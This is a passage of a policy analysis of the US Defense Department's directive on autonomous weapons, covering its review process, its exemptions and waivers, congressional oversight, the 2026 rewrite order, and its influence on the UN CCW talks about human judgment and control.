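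American officials have sometimes described the policy as stricter than this. In June 2026 a Defense Department official told NOTUS, for *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". In ordinary usage, a human in the loop approves each attack. The directive does not require this approval and provides a procedure for approving weapons that work without it, so it gives foreign governments no American commitment to human approval of every strike. The official may have meant only that a person always decides to launch, or may have been describing current practice.

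Some of the other requirements are more definite. A weapon must complete its attack within a period and an area that match the commander's intentions, and if it can't, it must break off or request further input from the operator. Its controls must show trained operators what the weapon is doing and how to switch its functions off. Anyone who authorises or operates it must follow the law of war and the rules of engagement, the orders that set out when a force may fire.

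Designers must also minimise the probability and consequences of failures. The glossary defines this as reducing unintended attacks "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". It expressly does not mean achieving the lowest possible risk, which a weapon could do by never firing. Lieber's concept of military necessity gave commanders similar discretion, although he listed specific prohibitions alongside it.

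### Testing and senior review

Testers must try every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon in realistic conditions, against an adversary who adapts and uses countermeasures. They must look for unexpected behaviour and, for systems that use AI, confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram the software. Once a weapon is in service, the armed force that owns it must watch for changes in its design or surroundings that call for new tests. These duties require staff, but Liang reports that the Pentagon's budget request for 2027 would cut the office that oversees operational testing by two-thirds.

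Autonomous weapons outside a few exempt categories need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before entering service. The Under Secretary of Defense for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer, must approve at both stages. The third official is the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering at the first stage and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment at the second. Formal development starts after engineers have completed a preliminary design, so they can research an autonomous weapon and work out much of its design without any of these approvals.

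At the first review, the officials check the design and the plans. They must verify that the weapon can allow appropriate human judgment, that its method of choosing targets accounts for risks to everything else nearby, and that lawyers have made a preliminary assessment. At the second review, they check results, including whether operators have the necessary training and whether a full legal review is complete. Officials must review an approved weapon again if changes to its algorithms, missions, targets or expected surroundings take it outside what they approved.

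The directive exempts four kinds of weapon from the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend a crewed vehicle, ship or base against sudden or massed attacks, and fire only at objects;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels, again only against objects;
- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against objects.

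An exempt weapon still has to meet the rules on human judgment, testing and legal review, and the Pentagon's purchasing rules must require officials to document why it is exempt.

The Pentagon's directive includes a flowchart to help officials decide how it applies. Suppose the US Navy proposes a new gun to shoot down missiles in the last seconds before they hit a warship. It would resemble the Navy's existing Phalanx gun, which can detect incoming missiles by radar and fire at them automatically while a sailor supervises. Suppose the Army also proposes a munition that flies over an area, searches for armoured vehicles and dives on any it recognises.

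| Question | Ship's gun | Searching munition |
|---|---|---|
| Does an earlier approval cover it, or is it only for semi-autonomous use? | No | No |
| Does it defend a crewed platform or base against sudden or massed attack, under supervision and only against objects? | Yes | No |
| Does it defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels, under supervision and only against objects? | No | No |
| Does it use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects? | No | No |
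| Result | Exempt from senior review | Senior review before development and again before fielding |

One "yes" is enough for an exemption. The Army could also get one for its munition, without changing the airframe, by restricting the munition to particular vehicle formations selected by an operator. The Navy would lose its exemption if it wanted the gun to fire automatically at people in small boats, because people do not count as objects. The review therefore applies mainly to weapons used for attack and weapons that target people.

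If the three officials refuse, the flowchart ends with the instruction "Do not develop or field the system." But in cases of "urgent military need" any of the reviewing officials may ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive the review. The waiver covers only the senior review, so the law of war and the policy that weapons must allow appropriate human judgment still apply.

### What the directive leaves out

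The directive covers only organisations within the Defense Department. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), which has carried out its own drone strikes, is outside the department, and so are the border and police agencies. If the CIA developed an autonomous weapon for its own use, the directive would not require it to seek the three signatures.

The Pentagon also excluded several kinds of equipment from the directive's rules, including cyber weapons, unarmed vehicles, unguided munitions and mines. A mine arguably fits the definition of an autonomous weapon better than most drones do, because a soldier arms it and leaves, and it attacks whatever sets it off. Excluding mines makes administrative sense because they have their own policies and treaties, but it means the directive's definition covers more than its rules do. Software that is not itself a weapon system also falls outside the rules,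 even if it recommends targets. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the definition should include such software.

### How much has the Pentagon used the review?

The public does not know how many weapons have gone through the senior review, or whether any have failed it. In September 2023 a spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the Pentagon could not comment on the process "with regard to any particular weapon system". Nearly three years later, DefenseScoop (2026) still found the department "largely unforthcoming" about how it applied the directive. Just Security wrote in July 2026 that it knew of no report that the United States had fielded an offensive autonomous weapon, and of no official statement that it had not.

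Congress should know more because the Pentagon has to report to it. Basumallik and colleagues describe the reporting duties that Congress has added in three successive years through the National Defense Authorization Act, the yearly law on defence policy. The act for 2024 requires the Pentagon to brief the defence committees within 30 days of any change to its directive on autonomous weapons. The act for 2025 requires annual reports to the committees until the end of 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons that the Pentagon has approved or deployed, including any that received a waiver.

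Section 1061 of the act for 2026 requires the Pentagon to notify the committees in writing within 30 days of granting a waiver, giving the reasons, a description of the weapon and the expected duration. The notice must be unclassified but may include a classified annex. Basumallik and colleagues point out that the Pentagon need not send another notice if a waiver outlasts its expected duration, so a temporary exception could continue for years with little scrutiny.

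Even a published count would be hard to interpret. A low number could mean that officials ignore the directive. It could also mean that the directive deters manufacturers, who can avoid two rounds of senior approval by leaving the choice of targets to a person, as Anduril reportedly did with the Altius. Or companies and programme managers may describe their weapons as semi-autonomous to save time. Because the classification depends partly on intended use, outsiders would have trouble telling whether a weapon's autonomy is actually restricted or only described that way.

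### What changed between 2012 and 2023

Ashton Carter, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, issued the first version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons systems in November 2012. The Pentagon requires its directives to be renewed periodically, and a ten-year limit was one reason it issued a second version on 25 January 2023. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), an official news article on the release, lists the other reasons as new technology, a reorganised department and a changed security environment. According to the article, "the core of the directive remains unchanged".

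A comparison of the two texts largely confirms this. The standard of appropriate human judgment, the two-stage review, the waiver and the definition of an autonomous weapon all date from 2012. The definition's wording differs slightly, as the version that the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) quoted in 2012 refers to intervention "by a human operator", while the 2023 version refers only to "an operator". The meaning is the same because the 2023 glossary defines an operator as a person.

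The revisers added a definition of specific target groups, the department's ethical principles for AI and a working group to support the reviewing officials. The 2012 version had no exemption for weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles, and the revisers added one. This was a modest relaxation, because it let a supervised weapon on an uncrewed boat avoid the senior review on much the same terms as one on a crewed ship.

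So the main terms survived ten years under Presidents Obama, Trump and Biden. But nobody had tested them much, since few weapons before the war in Ukraine could have needed the review.

### The order to rewrite it in 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, a set of orders on AI in the military and the intelligence agencies. Section 3 gave the Secretary of War 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09, and requires a review every year after that. (The administration has used "Department of War" as a secondary name for the Defense Department since September 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*.)

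No new version of the directive appears to have become public by the start of December 2026, so the January 2023 text remains the latest that other governments can read. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline, or it may have revised the directive without publishing the result, in which case it would still have had to brief the defence committees.

The memorandum describes what a new version should contain only in general terms. The new version must account for the rapid development of AI, respect the chain of command and fit the administration's wider policy. That policy calls for "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", and an official could easily count two rounds of senior review among those barriers. But the policy also requires AI systems to be reliable and controllable, and holds commanders accountable for using them lawfully. The White House did not tell the Pentagon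 whether to keep the standard of appropriate human judgment.

Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to the Pentagon to ask how the new directive would prevent autonomous weapons from hitting American troops (Gallego, 2026). He also warned that the United States could lose its bases or overflight rights in other countries after an accident, and doubted that 90 days was enough time to study such risks. Michael Horowitz, a former official whom the Biden administration assigned to update the directive in 2022, was less worried. He told NOTUS that the existing text could adapt to new technology and that he trusted the military to want reliable weapons.

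Horowitz's argument is sound on reliability, since an army has every reason to avoid a weapon that attacks its own side. But a weapon can be reliable without anyone exercising judgment over its targets. A munition that always hits armoured vehicles is reliable even if nobody has considered whether a particular vehicle is carrying wounded soldiers. Horowitz seems to recognise this, because he also suggested that Congress could write the role of human decision-makers into law.

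The requirement for yearly review may matter more in the long run than the first update. CSIS notes that it puts the directive on a fixed revision cycle for the first time. The older rule set only a ten-year maximum. Regular revision is sensible for a policy on software, and Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, told NOTUS that any such policy would be out of date within six months. Yearly review also gives each administration a regular chance to change the rules without consulting anyone abroad.

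### Attempts to put the review into law

Congress could make the rules more durable, because a president cannot repeal a statute by memorandum. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee included detailed provisions on autonomous weapons in its draft of the defence act for 2027. Liang traces most of the language to a bill by two Democratic senators, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, which the committee's Republican majority accepted. Another Democrat, Mark Kelly, contributed a provision meant to keep humans in authority over lethal force, according to *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026).

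The Senate draft would write the existing review process into law, along with standards for testing. Breaking Defense (2026) quotes the committee's summary, which also lists prohibited uses and a central repository for incident reports. Liang says the repository would cover near misses as well as failures. The draft repeats the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and makes it more specific. Weapons would have to allow operators to supervise them, intervene and end an attack, and would have to record how they selected targets.

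If the final law contained these requirements and officials applied them strictly, it would go well beyond the directive, which allows the Pentagon to approve a weapon that nobody can recall after launch. A law that required every weapon to allow supervision and intervention could rule out a munition designed to work where the enemy jams all radio links, and the ability to work despite jamming is one of the main military reasons for wanting autonomy. Whether the law ruled out such munitions would depend largely on whether supervision had to be continuous. NOTUS notes that the draft still does not explain in detail what human judgment should involve.

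The draft would also prohibit using AI or autonomous systems for a decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. NOTUS reports that it would bar the military from using AI to track constitutionally protected groups or individuals in the United States. But the draft also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. It does not directly address the directive's waiver, so Basumallik and colleagues consider it unclear whether the waiver would survive.

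The House committee's version leaves much more to the Pentagon. It would give the department a year after the act becomes law to update the directive, and would require procedures to identify the commander or operator responsible for authorising, supervising and ending each use of force. It would also go beyond current policy by extending the directive to mission planning. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* quotes Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, who called this a "big change".

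MeriTalk reported that both committees approved their drafts in June, by 44 votes to 12 in the House and 18 to 9 in the Senate. The two chambers then had to pass their own versions, agree on a common text and send it to the president. They had not agreed on one by 22 October 2026, when the Center for American Progress, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, was still urging them to include strong rules. The senior review was therefore not required by law that autumn, and the Pentagon could rewrite it as it wished, provided it told Congress.

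### British and French policies

Britain's nearest equivalent is JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024. It covers every military use of AI, from office software to weapons. Each part of the ministry must appoint a senior officer responsible for AI, and project teams must assess ethical risks and refer the more serious ones to higher levels for approval. The ministry's condition for weapons comes from a 2022 policy paper, which calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. People can be involved by supervising the attack or by setting limits beforehand. This standard is very close in substance to the American one and equally flexible.

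France has gone further and renounced a narrowly defined class of weapon. In 2019 the armed forces minister, Florence Parly, said that France would not entrust decisions of life and death to a fully autonomous machine. Two years later the ministry's ethics committee distinguished "fully autonomous" lethal weapons, which it said France should not develop, export or use, from lethal weapons that merely include some autonomy. The first category covers only weapons that can change their own rules of operation and act without any assessment by the military command. The Army's searching munition from the earlier example would probably fall outside it if a commander had set the search area and targets, although the United States counts that munition as autonomous and requires senior review. The American government has not ruled out any class of autonomous weapon, but it regulates weapons that armies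 are actually building, whereas few armies say they want the kind France has renounced.

### The directive beside the Lieber Code

| | Lieber Code, 1863 | Directive 3000.09, 2023 text |
|---|---|---|
| Addressee | Officers and soldiers in the field | Mainly officials who design, test, buy and approve weapons; commanders to a lesser extent |
| Subject | Treatment of prisoners, civilians, property and enemy fighters | Design, testing and approval of weapons with autonomous functions |
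| Sanction | Death and other punishments for named offences; retaliation against the enemy | Refusal to approve the weapon; no penalties of its own |
| Permanence | In use until 1914 | Reissued after ten years; new version ordered after three more, with yearly review |

The US directive would be harder for another country to borrow than Lieber's code because it addresses particular officials. Any army could have adopted Lieber's rules on flags of truce or escaped prisoners with little change, because every army deals with both. Another government adopting the directive would have to replace posts such as the Under Secretary of Defense for Acquisition and Sustainment with its own, and a treaty could hardly prescribe which of a country's officials must approve a weapon. Other countries or a treaty could still adopt the directive's definitions, its standard of human judgment, its limits on time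 and area, and its general duty to test.

In subject matter, Directive 3000.09 is closer to the Pentagon's 1974 instruction on legal reviews of weapons than to the Lieber Code. The directive and the instruction both require a government to examine its weapons before using them. The Lieber Code specified what a lieutenant could do to a captured guerrilla, and the prisoner could in principle point to the article. A person in the path of an autonomous weapon could find no such rule in the directive, only a requirement that the weapon's operators obey the law of war, which already bound them.

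An official who let a weapon skip its review might lose their job, but the directive itself prescribes no punishment and gives other states no grounds for complaint. Refusing approval could still be quite effective, because a weapon that never enters service can't break any rule. Lieber's penalties, by contrast, applied only after someone had committed an offence and someone else had reported it.

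The Lieber Code remained unchanged partly through neglect, but this gave Europeans a fixed text to translate, teach and quote for half a century. The central definition in Directive 3000.09 has also been stable so far and could remain so through several yearly reviews, but a government cannot count on that. If its diplomats adopted the 2023 wording for a treaty, the American delegation might have instructions within a year to defend a different text.

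## Has the American directive shaped other states' policies and the treaty drafts?

Directive 3000.09 has influenced the wording of international drafts more than the rules of foreign armies. In 2023 the United States and five other governments used its definition of an autonomous weapon in a proposal to the United Nations. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that 128 states accepted a text in September 2026, and that text contains a reworked version of the definition. The directive's central standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment", has had less influence, and even Britain and France, two close allies, wrote their own standards.

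### Should national rules come first?

In 2013 the American law professors Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman argued that a ban on autonomous weapons would not work and that the existing law of war could govern them. A year later they joined Daniel Reisner, a former head of the Israeli military's international law department, to turn the argument into a programme. Anderson, Reisner and Waxman (2014), in *Adapting the Law of Armed Conflict to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, took their definition from the Pentagon's directive and proposed work on three tiers:

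- **International.** States would eventually need some kind of instrument, but not a ban or a moratorium. It would confirm that existing law applies and that states must review these weapons. It could also set out what a commander must know before using one, or require an override switch.
- **National.** Every country, and especially those developing such weapons, should write its own rules and publish at least the general policy. The three lawyers cited the directive as a step in this direction.
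- **Industry and armed forces.** Manufacturers need to know what they may build, and armies need operating procedures. Both should advise on the rules because often only they understand the practical problems.

Anderson and colleagues wanted to put off a treaty mainly because they thought governments rarely obey one unless it mostly records what they already do. They expected states to reach common practices gradually, by building weapons and sharing what they learned. If formal negotiations began too early, governments would commit themselves to "rigid political positions" before they knew much about the technology. They also thought that automation would arrive in small steps, with no obvious point at which to forbid the next one. They expected some autonomous weapons to spare civilians, by striking before a target moved or by removing a soldier's fear and anger from the decision.

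Anderson and colleagues preferred all three tiers to advance in parallel, each drawing on the others, rather than international work waiting until the national rules were finished. But they expected treaty rules to come last, once shared standards had become established.

History partly supports this. The Hague rules on prisoners, a subject armies knew well, outlasted the 1899 bans on gas and on bombing from balloons. But most national manuals that resemble the Lieber Code appeared after the Brussels conference of 1874, so that negotiation did not depend on matching national rules.

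The programme also has a timing problem. Anderson and colleagues wanted rules before armies fielded autonomous weapons in large numbers, and called this opportunity "probably short-lived". But they also wanted the rules to record practices that had converged during years of actual development. A government that waits for practices to converge may miss the opportunity to set rules early, and national rules may never converge. In September 2026 the Austrian delegate warned of "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations" that could undermine international law, according to the transcript of preparations for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

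### The guiding principles of 2019

The Group of Governmental Experts, the body that drafts text on autonomous weapons under the CCW, agreed on ten guiding principles in 2018 and added an eleventh in 2019. They affirm that the law of war applies fully to these weapons, that humans remain responsible for using them, and that states should assess risks and guard against theft by terrorists. They do not define an autonomous weapon, and they include neither the directive's standard of human judgment nor the rival standard of meaningful human control. The eleventh principle instead uses the term "human-machine interaction", which did not commit anyone to either standard.

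Still, the eleventh principle contains the idea behind the American standard, because it also makes the extent of human involvement depend on factors such as the operational context and the characteristics of the whole weapon. The Americans may well have helped to add this, but any government that wanted room for manoeuvre could have asked for it.

Under another principle, states should consider how the technology could help armies comply with the law of war. The United States' *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2020), a statement to the group, relied on this principle to argue that securing humanitarian benefits was one of the main challenges. This was a favourite American argument, but it did not come from the directive.

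The principle on legal reviews comes from a different source, article 36 of Additional Protocol I, which it repeats almost word for word. The United States does not accept article 36 even as custom, but its own rule on weapons reviews probably came out of the same debate in the 1970s, so on this point the directive and the principles have a common origin.

### The draft articles of 2023

The clearest case of copying came in March 2023, within two months of the directive's reissue, when Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Britain and the United States submitted draft articles on autonomous weapons to the Group of Governmental Experts. According to *Exploring the 2023 U.S. Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, an article published by the Brazilian think tank CEBRI, the draft used the directive's new definition. This is weak evidence that the definition had persuaded anyone, since the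 United States was one of the sponsors, but it does show that five allies were willing to sponsor a draft that used it.

The CEBRI article also credits the directive with influencing the draft's rule on precautions, which requires an attacker to do what is "practicable or practically possible" to spare civilians. This is unlikely, because the phrase has been in the CCW's protocols since 1980 and the directive's passage on reducing failures to acceptable levels is worded quite differently. Another article in the draft, on applying the law through a responsible chain of command, came from the group's 2019 report.

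The same article criticizes the new definition for replacing "human operator" with "operator". The directive's glossary defines an operator as a person, but in American law a "person" can be a company, so the article suggests that a machine acting for a company could one day count as the operator. This seems far-fetched because the policy still requires human judgment over the use of force. Other governments nevertheless wanted to avoid the ambiguity, and the Group of Governmental Experts wrote "human operator" into its later drafts. On this point, the drafts are closer to the American wording of 2012 than to that of 2023.

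### The Political Declaration and the REAIM summits

The United States also tried to spread its policy outside the United Nations. In February 2023, at the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague, it launched a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. In the first version, it used the directive's phrase, asking states to ensure "appropriate levels of human judgment" in developing and using military AI. It used the word "control" only for decisions about nuclear weapons.

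The version that the State Department released in November 2023, which other governments endorsed, omitted both passages. It calls only for personnel to exercise "appropriate care". It kept the directive's procedure in general terms: senior officials should oversee the most consequential systems, engineers should test them throughout their lives, operators should understand their limits, and someone should be able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. The endorsing governments did not have to copy the American requirement for three signatures, but they did promise something similar.

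By the end of 2024, 58 states had endorsed the Declaration, but China, Russia and India had not. It is not legally binding. The Trump administration does not appear to have withdrawn it, but there is little sign that American diplomats are still asking other states to endorse it.

The REAIM summits have lost support among the great powers. The United States and China both backed the 2023 call to action. At Seoul in 2024, about sixty states, including the United States but not China, endorsed a blueprint that mentioned both human judgment and human control over the use of force. At A Coruña in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 states attending signed the final text. Britain, France, Germany, South Korea and Ukraine signed, but the United States and China did not. The American government had helped start this series of political texts, and its allies were now continuing it without American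 support.

### Matching phrases in the rolling text

From 2024 the Group of Governmental Experts worked from a rolling text, a running draft of possible treaty elements kept by its Dutch chair, Ambassador Robert in den Bosch. The table compares the directive with the *Rolling text* (2025) of the GGE on LAWS, dated 18 December 2025, and with the wording that the chair explained on the last day of talks in September 2026. (LAWS stands for lethal autonomous weapons systems.)

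| Subject | Directive 3000.09 | United Nations text | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | "can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator" (2012) | "can identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator" (2025) | Influence |
| Groups of targets | An operator may choose "specific target groups" (2023) | "specific group of targets" (2026) | Probably influence |
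| Human role | "appropriate levels of human judgment" | "context-appropriate human judgement and control" (2025) | A compromise between the American standard and its rival |
| Accidents | Reduce "unintended engagements" to acceptable levels | Reduce the risk of "unintended engagements" (2025) | Probably influence |
| Legal review | Lawyers must review each weapon | Review whether its use would be unlawful "in some or all circumstances" (2025) | Common ancestry in article 36 |

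Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* records that in the December version of the definition, the chair replaced "user", the word in earlier drafts, with "operator" and restored "identify", which is not in the American definition. Some delegations had feared that "identify" would narrow the category, presumably by excluding weapons that leave identification to a person. To address this concern, the chair added that a weapon can still qualify when a human has set the parameters of its targets.

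The American definition had been circulating for over a decade by then. According to the CEBRI article, it was widely used in the international debate, and campaigning organisations had adopted it too. A diplomat could therefore have taken the directive's wording from a campaigner's report without reading the directive itself.

The match on groups of targets is stronger evidence because the detail is so small. According to the United Nations transcript, the chair told delegates that a "specific group of targets" meant a group chosen by the people planning or carrying out the attack, such as "a particular formation". It did not mean a whole class of targets from which the weapon selected what to strike. The Pentagon had drawn the same distinction in 2023, and one of its examples was a formation of tanks. This match is the same kind of evidence as Lieber and the Hague drafters both including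 newspaper reporters and sutlers among possible prisoners. It doesn't prove that an American delegate supplied the phrase, but independent invention seems unlikely.

The two definitions treat intended use differently. The Pentagon can treat a weapon as semi-autonomous if its forces mean to use it only that way. In den Bosch stated that the UN characterisation depends on what a weapon can do, and that the group had rejected proposals based on a weapon's purpose or primary function. The Altius drone can reportedly complete a mission alone, although an operator decides whether it attacks. It would therefore seem to count as autonomous under the UN characterisation but not under the Pentagon's definition.

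On accidents, the December text resembles the directive in more than two words. It recommends understandable controls, written guidance and trained personnel to prevent unintended engagements, and the directive requires much the same combination. Both documents also include limits on the time and area of an attack, but these are poor evidence of borrowing. The Red Cross delegate observed in September that such measures reflect existing military practice with any weapon.

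Other passages in the rolling text use language a century older than the directive. The text states that the right to choose methods or means of warfare "is not unlimited", which comes from article 22 of the Hague Regulations, and it includes a version of the Martens Clause of 1899. The influence of the Hague Conventions on the text is at least as clear as that of the directive.

### "Judgment" against "control"

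Suppose a commander studies an area, concludes that an attack on armoured vehicles there would be lawful, and launches a munition that will search for them. He has exercised judgment. An hour later, an ambulance convoy drives into the area. He may already have done his duty if the rule requires only judgment, but if it requires control, that also depends on whether he had limited the munition tightly enough or could still call it back.

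Many governments at first asked for "meaningful human control", while the United States, Russia and Israel refused it. Anderson and colleagues had rejected it in 2014, arguing that the aim should be to reduce harm in war, whether a human or a machine achieved this. The rolling text combined the rival terms, "control" and "judgement". Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* describes a November 2024 version that prohibited weapons operating without context-appropriate human control and judgement. By December 2025 the text no longer contained that prohibition, but said that such judgement and control was "needed" to comply with the law and listed measures that states "should" take to ensure it.

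Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) asked for the prohibition and said that the concept mattered more than the term. Several states, however, cared a good deal about the term. During the final session, In den Bosch proposed changing "human judgment and control" to "control and human judgment", so that "human" no longer clearly applies to "control".

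The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a computer-generated transcript, records each side's concerns in the debate that followed. Israel supported the change, arguing that the old phrase suggested continuous human control over a weapon in operation, whereas people could exercise judgment in advance when designing the weapon and planning the mission. Britain, Australia and Japan also supported it. The British delegate argued that human mechanisms were only part of the controls an army needs, and that the essential thing was human judgment in applying the law.

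Pakistan replied that the new wording could imply that a machine might control itself. The delegate said it was always people who limited the area and duration of an attack or kept the ability to switch a weapon off. Sri Lanka worried about criminal responsibility, which depends on what a person knew and intended. If control became a technical matter, a court would struggle to convict a commander for what an algorithm did. China also wanted to keep the old order, but for almost the opposite reason. It considered control the core of the provision and judgment a part of it, whereas Sri Lanka put judgment first and saw control as the means of enforcing it.

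States disagreed most sharply about what happens after launch. Ireland had proposed that people must remain able to act on their judgment throughout the weapon's operation. Singapore objected that an air-defence system may have only seconds to react, too few for anyone to intervene meaningfully. Finland pointed out that every weapon has a point after which nobody can call it back. Norway answered that the proposal did not demand constant control, only that someone be able to act on a new judgment whenever changed circumstances meant the law required one.

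The Red Cross proposed to resolve this by distinguishing control of a weapon from control of its effects. Its delegate said that existing law does not necessarily require direct control of the weapon, but does require people to control the effects of each attack. A commander could do this before launch by choosing a small area, a short period and targets that are always military. This answers Singapore's objection well, because a ship's gun that fires only at incoming missiles is under control in this sense even if no sailor has time to react. A munition that roams widely for hours is harder to control in this way.

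The American delegate named three measures as always necessary: a responsible chain of command, an assessment of the expected effects, and steps to limit harm to civilians. He would have required commanders to monitor a weapon, or to redirect or cancel its attack, only "to the extent feasible". He did not press for "appropriate levels of human judgment", and in this long intervention he cited the group's 2019 report three times but never cited the directive. This was sensible diplomacy, since other states had agreed to the report, but it also suggests that the directive carries little authority of its own among the delegates.

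The group adopted the reversed phrase. The chair summarised the result as a requirement of control and human judgment to ensure compliance with "international law applicable in armed conflict", wording that the United States had proposed. Even the earlier phrase had been a concession for Belgium and Norway, which had started from a stricter idea of human control. The outcome is therefore nearer to the American position than most earlier drafts were, but it still contains the word "control", which the directive's standard avoids.

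### What the United States did not export

Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that in the last days of the talks, states cut references to design and development, to ethical considerations, and to weapons being predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. It blames Russia and the United States, among others, for insisting on changes. The chair had already removed a paragraph on manufacturing and transferring unlawful weapons. He explained, in the United Nations transcript for 3 September, that some delegations thought "shall" sounded like a treaty, while "should" might weaken duties that states already had.

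These cuts are striking because the directive is mostly about design and development. It also requires reliability, and the CEBRI article counts explainability among the ideas that the 2023 version introduced. The text that states adopted still includes measures for different stages of a weapon's life. But the American government apparently regards many of its own requirements as good policy for the Pentagon rather than as duties it should owe to other countries. The Navy had the opposite difficulty with its code of 1900, because only a treaty could have extended the code to its enemies. In 2026 the United States has working rules at home and sees less need for a treaty to match them.

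### Is the American standard too weak to export?

Human Rights Watch opposes the directive's standard and does not regard a national policy as a substitute for a treaty. It objects that "appropriate" has no fixed content, so the government using the weapon decides how much human judgment is enough. In 2016 it argued, in a passage that the CEBRI article quotes, that "control" is more likely to leave people with the power to reverse a machine's decision. Sri Lanka made the related point in September that an army could invoke the operational context to lower the threshold whenever convenient.

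The directive also lacks the rule campaigners most want, a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC proposed such a ban in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) because it could hardly imagine realistic combat in which these weapons would not risk striking civilians, the wounded or soldiers trying to surrender. The Pentagon requires senior review for such weapons but allows officials to approve them, and a treaty that copied the American standard would do the same.

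Defenders of the flexible standard reply that states at war, or expecting war, will accept no other kind. Much of what happened in Geneva supports them. Russia told the preparatory meeting that states should decide for themselves what forms of human control to use. Israel wanted the list of control measures to apply only "where appropriate", and Australia said it could not support wording that made them compulsory in all circumstances. Even the Norwegian and Danish delegates, who wanted more, agreed that the right kind of human involvement varies with the situation.

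Ukraine does not fit this reply well. Few countries have a stronger military reason to want autonomous weapons, yet its delegate defended the references to international law and to control, and opposed removing the criteria for judging an attack. He said that leaving a term undefined could be a deliberate strategy, but that states should adopt it "with our eyes open". So a state at war can accept more definite wording than the directive's, at least in a text that does not bind it.

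The reply is right that states won't accept a fixed level of human control for all weapons, and one probably wouldn't make sense for a ship's missile defences anyway. But the standard need not be as open as the American one. A rule could let the degree of control vary while requiring some limit on the targets, area and duration of every attack. The Red Cross argued for this in September. Its delegate noted that the measures set no particular number of hours or kilometres, so armies would keep their flexibility even if the measures were compulsory.

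### The nineteenth-century parallel

The early spread of the directive's definition resembles how Johann Caspar Bluntschli spread Lieber's code. Law professors and campaigners took the definition from a Pentagon document and used it as a general description of autonomous weapons, so that diplomats could adopt it without adopting American policy. The national manuals that followed Lieber's code have less of a parallel. British and French officials have written their own rules, and no foreign army is known to have adopted the directive as a whole.

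The agreed text of September 2026 most resembles the Brussels Declaration of 1874. In both cases governments went through a draft line by line, kept some wording of national origin, rewrote the parts that mattered most to them, and produced a text without legal force. But at Brussels the Russian government, which had proposed the conference, wanted a binding code, and the American government was absent. In Geneva the Americans helped shape the wording, and France and Portugal reminded their colleagues that they were not negotiating a treaty. Türkiye joined the consensus on the last day but put on record that the group's work should not become the basis for a binding instrument.

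## Who supports a binding treaty, and who can block it?

The text that states agreed on in September 2026 was not binding. Two months later, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) met in Geneva to decide whether to turn it into a treaty. Most wanted to start negotiating one, but Russia and the United States did not, and under the CCW's procedure either country could have blocked negotiations on its own.

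### How the CCW makes law

States adopted the CCW in 1980 as a framework convention, a treaty that sets out general provisions and leaves the rules on each kind of weapon to separate protocols. It has five protocols so far, according to Løvold's *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (2026), and one on autonomous weapons would be the sixth. A state chooses which protocols to join and has no duties under the others. The convention has 128 parties. The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, often cited as a ban on a weapon no one had yet used, had 111 in May 2026, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report.

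The CCW rarely adopts new protocols. The Guardian reported that it had passed no new law regulating weapons in thirty years, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026). This is true only if one excludes the 2003 protocol on explosive remnants of war, which mainly concerns clearing up after the fighting.

The parties to the CCW make every decision by consensus, from setting their agenda to adopting a new protocol. In practice, this means that nobody objects. Løvold (2026) points out in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* that many international bodies can settle procedural disputes by majority vote, but the CCW cannot. He quotes Yvette Issar of the Quaker United Nations Office, who argues that consensus has gradually shifted "from an aspiration to a requirement".

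A state that wants a treaty can veto a weak mandate, just as Russia can veto a strong one. But the veto favors opponents of a treaty, because using it ends the talks and only they are content with that.

Governments probably block a protocol, rather than let others adopt one and decline to join, because it would affect even states that stayed out. Allies that had joined might refuse to host or help build a weapon it prohibited, and lawyers would cite it as evidence of customary international law. None of the objectors is on record as giving this reason, but it would explain why they fought over single words in a mandate that bound nobody.

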